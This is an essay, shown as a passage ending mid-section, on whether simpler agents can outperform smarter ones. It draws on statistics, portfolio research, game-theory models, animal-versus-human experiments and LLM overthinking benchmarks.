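A simpler method can also be more accurate, even when there is no penalty for thinking longer. Suppose an agent has to estimate an unknown quantity from five observations, each equal to the true value plus random noise with a variance of 1. The obvious estimate is the average of the five. A much simpler agent ignores the observations and always guesses zero.

The average is right on the whole, but it varies from one set of observations to the next. Its expected squared error is the variance divided by the number of observations, or 1/5. The lazy agent's guess never varies, so its squared error is just the square of the true value θ. The lazy agent is more accurate whenever

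$$\theta^2 < \tfrac15 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |\theta| < 0.447$$

If the true value is 0.3, always guessing zero has a squared error of 0.09, while guessing the average has 0.2. If the true value is 1, the errors are 1 and 0.2, so the agent that always guesses zero does much worse. Its chances of winning shrink with more data, and after 100 observations it wins only if the true value lies within 0.1 of zero.

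Statisticians describe the trade-off with a general formula, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use to explain why simple rules can predict well:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's estimates are from the truth on average, over all the samples it might have received. Variance is how much the estimates change from sample to sample. The lazy agent has bias and no variance, and the average has variance and no bias. A flexible method tends to have little bias because it can fit many patterns, but that also means it will fit accidental patterns in a small sample, which is called overfitting.

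Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to London's daily temperatures in 2000, using random samples of 30 days. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. In an invented example where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true pattern.

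Their main evidence concerns a rule called take-the-best. To decide which of two cities is larger, the rule goes through a list of cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, starting with the cue that has most often pointed to the right answer. It stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, picks the city that cue favours, and ignores the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, weights every cue and adds up the results.

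Across 20 studies with data from fields including biology, economics and sociology, take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision and regression looked up 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best made more accurate predictions about new ones. Before revealing the result, the researchers asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess it. The theorists typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody guessed that it would win.

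Later work compared take-the-best with neural networks and other more complex learners. In the first comparison, on the city data, take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when the training sample included up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind with larger samples. But the researchers had tested the methods partly on the cities used for training, which favours a method that overfits. When Brighton reanalysed the data and tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

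The rule doesn't always win. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments and compared take-the-best with a more laborious version that allows for dependencies between the cues. Take-the-best did better where every cue was as closely correlated with the answer as possible, but worse where the cues were uncorrelated with each other, even though it had no bias there. Both differences came almost entirely from variance.

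A comment published in 2011, *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered*, says their arguments and reanalyses have conceptual and methodological problems. But it is mainly about whether most people use such rules, and the rules could be accurate even if few people used them.

The simpler agent can beat an agent that overfits, but not one that makes the best possible use of the data. Suppose an agent knew that the true values on tasks like the five-observation one follow a bell curve around zero with a variance of 0.09. It should multiply the average of its observations by 0.09/(0.09 + 0.2), or about 0.31. Its expected squared error would then be about 0.06, compared with 0.09 for the lazy agent and 0.2 for the plain average. An ideal learner with the right prior would never do worse on average for having more data, if getting and using the data took no resources. Real learners can do worse with more data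 because they don't know exactly how much to trust it.

### Equal shares or optimal shares?

The best-known real test comes from investment. In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. The naive alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N assets. Markowitz's method would be at least as good as 1/N if the investor knew how the assets would behave, but in practice the investor has to estimate this from past returns, while 1/N requires no estimates. For 25 assets, Markowitz's method requires 350 estimates, made up of 25 average returns and 325 variances and covariances, which describe how the assets move separately and together. For 50 assets, it requires 1,325.

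DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 optimising models on seven datasets. They scored the models on new data by return relative to risk, the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, and how much trading the strategy required. No model was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they also calculated that the optimising methods would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of history to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and around 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

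"None is consistently better" is closer to a tie than to a victory for the simple rule, though popular accounts often present it as a victory. *Chasing Laplace's Demon*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, says that 1/N outperforms many sophisticated prediction models. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) describes the performance difference DeMiguel and colleagues found as statistically insignificant. However, an earlier version of their study, *How Inefficient is the 1/N Asset-Allocation Strategy?*, used ten datasets and reported that equal shares typically had a better return for their risk than the optimised portfolios. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins objects that Gigerenzer's account leaves out how messy the academic record behind it is.

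The finding has held up reasonably well, with some exceptions. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison with the same strategies in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*. But Bowei Li, then a doctoral candidate in finance at the University of Melbourne, reported a modified strategy that significantly outperformed equal shares on new data. If such results are right, they fit the statistical explanation. An investor who makes better use of noisy data can beat the naive rule, but the standard optimising methods don't do this reliably.

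### Knowing the answer from the start

An agent that hardly learns can beat a good learner if it starts with the right prior. Chess programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the result of every position with seven pieces or fewer. A program that looks up its moves in these tables never misplays such an ending, while a grandmaster who has to work out the moves sometimes does.

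When a biased coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, a forecaster that always gives heads a 70% chance and can't learn beats the counting rule by about 6 bits. But if someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads only 30% of the time, the fixed forecaster's total loss is about 1,370 bits, while the counting rule, starting afresh, has a loss of only 887. Over 1,000 tosses, the fixed forecaster stays ahead only if the share of heads is within about four percentage points of 70%.

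Evolution can supply the prior too. Some ants have to judge whether a crack in a rock is big enough for a nest. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, an ant runs around inside for a fixed time while leaving a scent trail, then later returns, takes a different route and notes how often it crosses the old trail. In nests of half the area, ants crossed it 1.96 times as often, very close to the factor of two that geometry suggests. The ant doesn't have to discover this method or understand why it works. Lieder and Griffiths think that for most human decisions too, evolution, childhood development and earlier learning have already produced a good rule, so the person doesn't have to work one out on the spot.

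In these cases the winner is more skilled at the task, but the learning happened earlier and somewhere else, so Chollet's formula would give the chess table a very low score. The no-free-lunch theorems also imply that a prior that helps in one world will hurt in another.

A prior that suits the task can also be small. The essay *More accurate models can be worse* imagines a hungry tourist whose map of restaurants and sights has been replaced by a thick book listing where every resident lives. The book holds far more information than the map, but none that the tourist needs. The mapmaker had already selected what visitors would want to know. A learner that memorized the whole book could know much more about the city than someone with the map and still be unable to find a restaurant.

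### Opponents who react

When the outcome depends on what others do, being less precise can be an advantage in itself. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied this with a mathematical model. Two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and not cooperating. At each step, one of them, picked at random, compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ it would have got from the other choice. It then switches with probability

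$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi' - \pi)}}$$

The number β is the player's sensitivity, and a lower β makes the player's decisions noisier. A player with β = 0 decides whether to switch by a coin toss, while a player with a very large β switches only when it would gain by switching.

In a snowdrift game, each player would like the other to do the work, but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. A summary by the University of Amsterdam gives the example of a shared office kitchen that everyone wants clean but nobody wants to scrub. In Couto and colleagues' version, each player gets 1 if both clean. If only one cleans, that player gets 0.1 and the other gets 1.5. If neither cleans, both get nothing.

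Suppose the noisy player (β = 2) is cleaning alone. Stopping would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so when its turn comes to reconsider, it stops 45% of the time. Then nobody is cleaning, and the sensitive player (β = 16) will start 83% of the time, because doing so raises its payoff from 0 to 0.1. Once it does, the noisy player gets 1.5. It is less likely to leave this position, since starting to clean would lower its payoff by 0.5. The sensitive player is less likely than the noisy one to stop cleaning alone, because it responds more strongly to the small loss.

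The equations of the model give these average payoffs:

| Player's own sensitivity | Opponent's sensitivity is 2 | Opponent's sensitivity is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

When a noisy player meets a sensitive one, the noisy player gets 0.74 and the sensitive one 0.63. The model includes no penalty for thinking, so that can't explain the win. But the noisy player barely gains from being noisy, since it would still get 0.73 if it were as sensitive as its opponent. The opponent's payoff changes much more, falling from 0.73 to 0.63. Noise therefore helps a lot here if the aim is to finish ahead of the other player, but it hardly matters if the aim is to get as much as possible.

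Noise doesn't help in every game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Couto and colleagues found that in such a game, a player with a sensitivity of 5 cooperated less and earned more than one with a sensitivity of 2. They then let sensitivity evolve, with successful players having more offspring. It often kept rising without limit in prisoner's dilemmas, but settled at a finite level in many snowdrift games. That level is about 5.58 for the kitchen payoffs above, according to an earlier version of the work, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*. In some games where the players need to coordinate, the population split into more and less sensitive groups.

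Two simple players can also do better together than two clever ones. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma lasts exactly ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Clever players can reason that there's no point in cooperating in the last round, because there are no later rounds to affect. The same then applies to the ninth round, and so on back to the first, so they never cooperate and get 10 points each. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move, get 30 each. In a direct match, though, a tit-for-tat player loses to one who always defects, by 9 points to 14.

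*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reports a related effect in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting a hare is safer. The simulated hunters did not know the payoffs in advance, and they coordinated on the stag when they learned slowly and were prone to mistakes.

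### Wouldn't a more intelligent agent just use the simple rule?

One could object that none of these agents was really beaten by a less intelligent one, because a more intelligent agent should notice when a fixed rule is the best way to do a task and use that rule. Where performance has a ceiling, this would only produce a tie. In the other cases, it should at least stop the more intelligent agent from losing.

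The objection is partly right, but noticing that a task is easy also takes effort. In the example of the easy and hard tasks, a third agent could inspect each task before choosing between the fixed rule and deliberation. If the inspection is always correct and lowers its score by 0.02, this agent scores 0.93 on the easy task, which is more than the deliberator's 0.89 but less than the fixed rule's 0.95. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent that inspects has the highest average, at 0.805, compared with 0.795 for always deliberating and 0.62 for always using the rule.

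If the inspection is wrong about one task in ten, the average falls to about 0.78, and the agent would do better to skip the inspection and deliberate on every task. Most of the drop comes from hard tasks that the agent mistakes for easy ones.

Russell and Subramanian point out that working out how much to compute takes time, and is often harder than the original problem. An agent might then have to think about how long to spend deciding how long to think. They propose looking for the program that does best overall across the situations the agent will meet, instead of optimising each decision separately. Such a program may contain a crude policy for when to stop computing, which will sometimes be wrong. Lieder and Griffiths also expect that even a mind that uses its resources well will need rules of thumb for choosing between its rules of thumb.

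With noisy data, choosing can go wrong even if it costs nothing. The lazy agent that always guesses zero beats the average of five observations if the true value is within 0.447 of zero. Suppose a cleverer agent tries to exploit this. It takes the average, and if the average is within 0.447 of zero, it guesses zero, otherwise it guesses the average. The expected squared errors, assuming that the noise follows a bell curve, are:

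| True value | Always guesses zero | Always guesses the average | Chooses between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.447 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

When the true value is zero, the agent that chooses between the two simple methods gets only a fifth of the lazy agent's advantage over the average. When the true value is 0.447, the two methods are equally good, and choosing between them is worse than using either. This happens because the agent picks a method using the same five noisy observations it would use to make the estimate. Other ways of combining the two methods work better, but without other information no agent can match the lazy one at zero and also do well when the true value is far from zero.

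The same difficulty arises in database software. Before running a search, a program called a query optimiser estimates how long various plans for it would take and picks the one with the shortest estimate. In a comment on *More accurate models can be worse*, a reader notes that when the optimiser picks a bad plan, the usual remedy is to give it more detailed statistics about the data, but that this occasionally makes it pick a worse one.

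The objection is strongest when the same task comes up repeatedly. An agent that will face a thousand easy tasks of one kind can inspect the first and apply the rule it finds to the rest. A penalty of 0.02 then becomes 0.00002 per task, and the agent's disadvantage almost disappears. The objection is weakest when a task comes up once, looks like a harder one and has to be done quickly. Insisting that an agent that misjudged such a task wasn't the more intelligent one would make the objection true by definition, and no one could then say which of two agents was more intelligent until they had seen which one won.

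## Do simpler animals or people with less working memory ever do better?

In several experiments, animals have done better than people at a task, and in a few, people with less working memory (the information someone can hold in mind and use at one time) have had an advantage over people with more. These results are evidence about conversion efficiency only if the comparison was fair. An animal that had more practice than the people, or wanted the reward more, could win for that reason alone. Instructions can also affect the result, since people usually get some and animals get none. We also need evidence from outside the experiment that the winner was less intelligent.

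Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, takes seriously the hypothesis that all vertebrates have comparable intellectual abilities, once researchers correct for differences in senses, movement and motivation. In the tests he discusses, pigeons either had the ability being tested or showed biases like those of people. The hypothesis is bold, but it is a good reason to look for evidence of learning ability within each experiment, even when comparing a pigeon with a student, instead of relying on the species.

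### Monkeys that take a shortcut

In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019) trained students and monkeys to move a cursor to a striped square, then to a dotted square, and then to a blue triangle, which appeared only after they had selected both squares. In half of the 192 test trials, the triangle was on the screen from the start, and subjects could succeed by going straight to it.

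| | Students | Rhesus macaques | Capuchin monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who passed training | 56 | 7 | 20 |
| Typical (median) training trials needed | 56 | 1,008 | 2,316 |
| Took the shortcut at the first chance | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Took it in more than 5% of possible trials | 22 | 7 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 92% | 86% |

Every monkey had used the shortcut by its eighth opportunity. The students who used it at all typically started at about the 43rd.

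The training figures provide independent evidence. The students learned the rule in about a fortieth of the trials the capuchins needed, so on Chollet's account they were much more efficient learners, at least of this rule. They had also used computers all their lives, which his formula would count as a prior. Yet the monkeys were far quicker to drop the rule when a better option became available.

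The shortcut made all three species faster and more accurate. When the triangle was visible from the start, they all got nearly every trial right. The students were more accurate overall because the monkeys made more mistakes on the trials that had no shortcut.

The students had less reason than the monkeys to avoid the longer method. A monkey got a banana-flavoured pellet for each correct trial, while a student heard a whoop and got the same course credit however well the session went. The students did have some incentive to be quick, because the researchers had asked them to work as fast and accurately as possible and they could leave early if they finished early.

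The results went against Watzek and colleagues' expectation that working memory would explain the difference. In an older version of the task, the squares lit up only briefly, so anyone following the rule had to remember where they were. Baboons took the shortcut in 99% of trials, while only 7.5% of people took it in more than 5% of trials. The baboons may have done so to avoid relying on their limited memories. If so, both monkeys and people should have had less reason to take the shortcut in the new version, where the squares stayed on the screen. But the monkeys still took it, and people took it more often than in the older version.

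The researchers now favour two other explanations. People may put the rule into words, which helps them learn it quickly but makes it harder to abandon. The shortcut was also less useful to the students, who hardly ever made a mistake with the long rule and so had almost no accuracy to gain, whereas the monkeys made enough mistakes with it to benefit from avoiding it. Switching methods also had a drawback for the students, who, unlike the monkeys, were less accurate with the long rule just after taking the shortcut.

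I find the second explanation partly persuasive, and it makes the students look less foolish, but it doesn't explain how stubborn people can be. In other studies with the older task, half the students kept using the long rule even after the instruction "Don't be afraid to try something new", and about 30% still used it after watching a video of the shortcut.

The basic result has replicated well, although every study used a version of the same task. Baboons, chimpanzees, capuchins and macaques have all used the shortcut more than any group of people tested. Among visitors to a zoo in Atlanta, children aged 7 to 10 were at least four times as likely as adults to use it, though more than half of the children didn't. Among the Himba, a seminomadic people in Namibia, 60–70% never adopted it, a smaller share than among Western students. Himba adults and American children can put a rule into words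 as well as students can, so language can't be the whole explanation. Watzek and colleagues suggest that formal schooling may teach people to look for one correct method and repeat it.

### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three. Most people think switching makes no difference and keep their first door.

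Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys as the doors and grain as the prize. The pigeons switched on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the odds so that staying won two times in three, and the pigeons learned to stay, switching on 4% of trials by day 15. They didn't need to understand the puzzle, because they could try both options and settle on the one that produced more food.

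Students who played the repeated game at first had no preference between switching and staying, and eventually switched about 70% of the time. At that rate a player wins 57% of trials, compared with 67% for always switching and 50% for choosing at random. National Geographic's *Pigeons outperform humans at the Monty Hall Dilemma* explains this as probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Switching wins two times in three, so a matcher switches two times in three. This wins less often than always switching, because switching is the better bet on every trial.

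The contest was far from equal. The students had 200 trials and the pigeons had more than 2,500. Herbranson and Schroeder also kept the pigeons at about 80% of the weight they would reach with unlimited food, so the birds badly wanted the grain.

When other researchers repeated the comparison, the pigeons' advantage mostly disappeared. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012), in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, found that students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did, though only a few members of each group came close to switching every time. When the researchers made switching win 90% of the time, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch almost always. The main difficulty for both species therefore seems to be noticing, from wins and losses alone, that one option wins twice as often as the other. Many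 of the preschool children always switched or always stayed from the start, so those who always switched played perfectly without having learned anything.

Instructions also matter. Mazur and Kahlbaugh had told their students that the best strategy wins about 67% of trials. Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018), in *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, told theirs only how to move the cursor and which sounds meant right and wrong. They tested 100 students, 24 capuchins and 7 macaques on a computer game with the same odds, and all three species learned to switch at high rates. The students switched slightly more often and learned to do so slightly earlier, though their lead over the macaques was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, macaques and students from the same university had switched much less consistently. The students in that study were given more explanation,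 but the new game was simpler in other ways too, so the instructions may not fully explain the difference.

Afterwards, the researchers gave people the puzzle in words. Only about one in five of those who hadn't met it before chose to switch, and having just learned to switch in the computer version made no clear difference. People can apparently learn the right choice from experience and still get it wrong by reasoning. Pigeons can't be tested on the written puzzle, so popular accounts that contrast birds that switch with people who stay are comparing a month of practice with a single reading.

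The pigeons may have learned to switch partly because they tend to have a favourite key. Watzek and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment in which pigeons that picked their own first key soon learned to switch, while pigeons whose first key the experimenters picked kept choosing at random. A pigeon that made both choices could peck its favourite key first and then learn to switch away from it, but a pigeon that made only the second choice used it to peck its favourite.

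In *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018) reviewed 18 years of research and found possible causes of human error at every stage of the problem, any one of which is enough to produce the wrong choice.

### Rats and striped patterns

The rats' win over people is harder to dismiss. *Rats outperformed humans on this learning task* (Jarrett, 2014) describes a study in which Vermaercke and colleagues trained 16 rats and 24 people to pick out target patterns of light and dark stripes. In one version of the task, the targets differed from the other patterns in a single feature, either the angle of the stripes or how closely they were packed. In the other version, they differed in both. When tested on new patterns, rats and people did about equally well on the single-feature version. On the two-feature version, the rats did just as well as they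 had on the single-feature one, but the people did worse.

Suppose that angle and packing are each scored from 0 to 1, that the patterns cover all combinations evenly, and that a pattern is a target if its angle score is higher than its packing score. The best rule that uses only the angle is to call a pattern a target when its angle score is above 0.5, which is right 75% of the time. A learner that compares each new pattern with the ones it remembers can do better, even if it could never state what makes a pattern a target.

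The researchers' explanation is roughly that people look for a rule they can put into words, while rats go by overall similarity, which happens to suit both versions. In the terms of the previous section, the rats won because they started with a better prior for the two-feature task.

Unequal motivation can't easily explain why the rats did better than the people. The rats were surely more motivated, since they were swimming through a water maze to reach a safe platform, while the people were working for a green triangle on a screen. But this was true in both versions of the task, and the two species tied in the single-feature version. The rats' result is therefore more convincing than the pigeons'.

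Later work supports both halves of it, though not by comparing rats and people directly. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues found in *Generalization of Category Knowledge and Dimensional Categorization* that both people and macaques had trouble applying two-feature categories to new patterns. Macaques have no language, so a habit of putting rules into words can't fully explain the trouble. *Selective attention in rat visual category learning* (2019) reports no significant difference between the two kinds of task in how accurately rats sorted new patterns. The claim that rats simply go by similarity looks less secure, because *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) presents evidence that rats, like people, can work out a rule by testing one hypothesis after another.

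Looking for rules is also often the better habit. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* (2015) describes experiments in which two signals together mean the opposite of what each means alone. For example, a light or a tone alone might mean food, while the two together mean no food. A learner that understands this rule, and then learns that two new signals each mean food, will expect no food when they appear together. Most of the people generalised in this way. The rats and pigeons had all mastered the original problems, but they all judged the new combination by its parts.

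On other visual tasks, people win easily. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans* (2023), people and rats learned to tell objects apart and then had to recognise them when they were turned, moved, resized or lit differently. The researchers flashed the images briefly and off to one side to offset people's sharper eyesight. People still did better, averaging 94% to the rats' 62%, and the gap remained significant after the researchers allowed for people's better scores in training. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), people were generally better than rats at finding their way through a maze with 25 different layouts. Rats did better in three layouts, but with that many comparisons, the weaker side would probably come out ahead in a few by luck.

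### Chimpanzees at a guessing game

Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play games in which each player touched the left or right side of a screen (*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, 2014). One player, the Matcher, won if both chose the same side, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they chose different sides. The researchers changed the Matcher's reward for a match on each side between games.

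Game theory predicts that the Matcher should choose each side half the time whatever these payoffs are, and that the Mismatcher should adjust to them instead. Suppose the Matcher gets 3 for a match on the left and 1 for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher chose each side equally often, the Matcher would do best by always going left. If the Mismatcher goes right three quarters of the time, the Matcher's average payoff is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for going left and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for going right, so the Matcher can't gain by favoring either side. The two players are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

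In the three games, the Mismatcher should have chosen the right-hand option 50%, 75% and 80% of the time. The chimpanzees averaged 50%, 73% and 79%. Two groups of people played the third game, and their choices differed from the prediction by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the chimpanzees.

The chimpanzees played many more trials than the people, but they were closer to the prediction even in their first 400, the number the people played. Neither side knew the other's payoffs at the start. The chimpanzees played for food against their own mothers or children, while the people played against strangers. The human group in Japan had no money at stake and the group in Bossou, Guinea, had strong incentives, yet they played alike, so poor motivation probably doesn't explain why people were further from the prediction than chimpanzees. People in other experiments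 have been about as far from equilibrium.

Martin and colleagues prefer the explanation that chimpanzees respond more strongly to their opponents' recent moves. The evidence for this is weaker. To estimate how fast each species learned, the researchers left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which a player had an extreme bias towards one side, and the difference between the species was then only just statistically significant.

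A more basic problem with calling this a win is that the chimpanzees never played against the people, and playing close to equilibrium doesn't necessarily mean earning more. As in rock-paper-scissors, every choice earns the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, so a player who departs from equilibrium against that opponent earns no less. In the simplest version of the game, where all wins are worth the same, if both players went right 63.5% of the time instead of 50%, the Matcher would win 53.6% of rounds and the Mismatcher 46.4%. An error as large as the average human one would thus lower the loser's win rate by less than 4 percentage points.

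### Ayumu's memory for numbers

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu is one of the best-known cases of an animal apparently outdoing people at a mental task. He saw nine numerals scattered over a screen. When he touched the lowest, white squares covered the other eight, and he had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. At five and a half, he succeeded more than 80% of the time and took only 0.67 seconds on average to touch the first numeral. Tetsuro Matsuzawa, who co-wrote the guessing-game study, has proposed that humans lost some of this kind of memory during evolution to make room in the brain for language.

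In an easier version of the test, five numerals appear for about a fifth of a second before squares cover them automatically. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that people who have trained on this version can do about as well as Ayumu, so the apparent difference between species on this version could be due to how much each had practiced.

Martin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no one had shown that a person could match Ayumu's speed and accuracy on the harder version. That would be stronger evidence if the people had practised for as long as he had. Even then, we would learn little about the two species by comparing one exceptional chimpanzee with ordinary people. The result also wouldn't show that a less intelligent agent can win by being simpler, since the proposed explanation is that Ayumu has more of a particular ability.

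### When learning well costs too much

Biologists can compare members of the same species, which avoids having to decide which species is less intelligent. They measure how well each animal learns and then see how it fares in life. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Fribourg in which researchers injected bitter quinine into pineapples and oranges and watched which fruit flies learned to avoid similar fruit. They bred from the fastest learners for 20 generations. The resulting flies learned much better than ordinary ones, but they died sooner, and their larvae lost out to slower-learning larvae. Other researchers later bred flies for long life and found that these flies were especially poor learners.

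No one is sure why. Nervous tissue takes a lot of energy to build and run, so a fly that builds more of it may have less energy for everything else, or the genes that improve learning may have other effects on the body. In either case, the fly is at a disadvantage even when it isn't using its ability to learn. Following a simple rule can save an agent the effort of deliberating, but it wouldn't remove the fly's disadvantage.

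Psychologists at the University of Exeter found that pheasant chicks that were quick to reverse what they had learned were less likely to survive. The chicks lived on managed land where food was always available in the same places. The researchers think the more flexible birds went looking for alternatives they didn't need, and so met more predators. The same flexibility could save a bird's life where food is harder to find.

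Cleverness often helps animals survive or breed. Mouse lemurs that do better on cognitive tests survive at higher rates, and some fast-learning fish breed more successfully. Both survival and breeding also depend on much more than learning, so the flies and pheasants are evidence that intelligence can do more harm than good in some environments. They aren't evidence that poor learners are better at any particular mental task.

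### People with less working memory

With people, researchers can give everyone the same instructions and rewards, and can measure working memory separately. The clearest result comes from an arithmetic study that Watzek and colleagues summarise in their paper on shortcuts. People learned a complicated rule for solving maths problems, then met problems that a simpler method would also solve. Those with less working memory were better at adopting the simpler method, while those with more tended to stick to the complicated rule. This is probably because people with less working memory found the complicated rule harder to use, so they had more to gain by dropping it. The result shows an advantage in choosing a method, not necessarily in getting more answers right.

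Having less working memory doesn't protect people from the mistake of staying with their first choice in the Monty Hall problem, even though pigeons can learn to avoid it. In the usual written version, the minority of adults who switch have more working memory on average than those who stay. People also switch less when they have to remember something else at the same time, according to the research that Watzek and colleagues review, although in one study they cite the extra burden may have helped.

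Limited working memory can also be a handicap when the old method stops working. In an experiment in which participants had to change their choices to keep succeeding, children and adults adapted, but pigeons kept making the old choices. The researchers suggested that the pigeons' limited working memory was the reason. The monkeys and the people doing arithmetic had an easier situation, because the old method still worked and the new one was optional.

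Expertise can get in the way much as a well-learned rule can. In one study, a familiar solution kept expert chess players from seeing a better one, and their performance fell to that of players three standard deviations below them in skill. But the positions were chosen to mislead experts, and the result is about knowledge. It doesn't show that the experts would have done better with less working memory or less intelligence.

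Children sometimes do better than adults too. Alison Gopnik and colleagues found that younger children outperformed adolescents and adults on one task because they were more willing to try different strategies. National Geographic reports that 13- and 14-year-olds are more likely than university students to work out that switching pays in the Monty Hall problem, and attributes the university students' worse performance to education. But age changes knowledge, schooling and willingness to explore as well as working memory, so these comparisons can't show which of them matters.

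All these results are exceptions, because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others and to do better at most tasks that require thought. The exceptions are also narrower than they seem. In the arithmetic study, people with more working memory became just as likely as everyone else to use the simple method when the researchers put them under stress. They had been able to use it all along, but had no reason to while the complicated rule worked for them.

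## Do weaker AI models beat stronger ones at easy tasks?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps take time and electricity, so researchers can measure the resources a model uses to think by counting tokens. Some reasoning models also have a version that answers directly. Comparing the two versions is fairer than comparing pigeons with students, because both start with much the same knowledge.

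On easy tasks, weaker models often get about as many answers right as stronger ones while using far fewer tokens. Cases where they get more answers right are much less common, and the clearest ones come from tasks that researchers designed to produce that result.

### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked early reasoning models for the sum of 2 and 3. On average, these models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models to reach the same answer. One reply from QwQ-32B-Preview contained 13 solutions. The reply reached the answer after 39 tokens but continued to 901, checking the sum by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

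The researchers also used three sets of mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. These are the results for an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1:

| Problems | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | R1 accuracy | R1 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary school (ASDiv) | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 |
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 |
| Competition (MATH500) | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 |

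Each extra thousand tokens was associated with a gain of about 2 percentage points on the easiest set, 5 on the middle one and 10 on the hardest. The two models differ in other ways too, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole gain. Llama could therefore come out ahead on the easiest problems if tokens were expensive, but it was never more accurate than the other model.

An ordinary model got more answers right than a reasoning model in only one of the comparisons. Qwen2.5-Math-72B beat QwQ by one percentage point on the grade-school problems, which is about 13 problems out of 1,319 and could easily be luck. It lost to QwQ by 6 points on the competition problems.

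Most of the extra solutions were unnecessary, because when a reply contained the right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. QwQ also wrote slightly more solutions per problem on the easiest set (3.5) than on the hardest (3.2). Researchers call this overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as using tokens on thought that improves performance little or not at all.

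Stronger models have little room to outscore weaker ones on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) reports results for 17 models that did no reasoning before answering its easy questions. They scored 81% to 97% on those and 3.5% to 32% on a set of hard ones. A general model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored 93.6% on the easy questions, while a mathematics model from the same family with 72 billion parameters scored 91.8%. On the hard questions, the larger model led by 8.2% to 5.1%. The larger model's specialisation probably explains part of the smaller one's lead on the easy questions, so that lead isn't purely an effect of size.

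### Puzzles of increasing difficulty

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the shortest solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used this puzzle and three others to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

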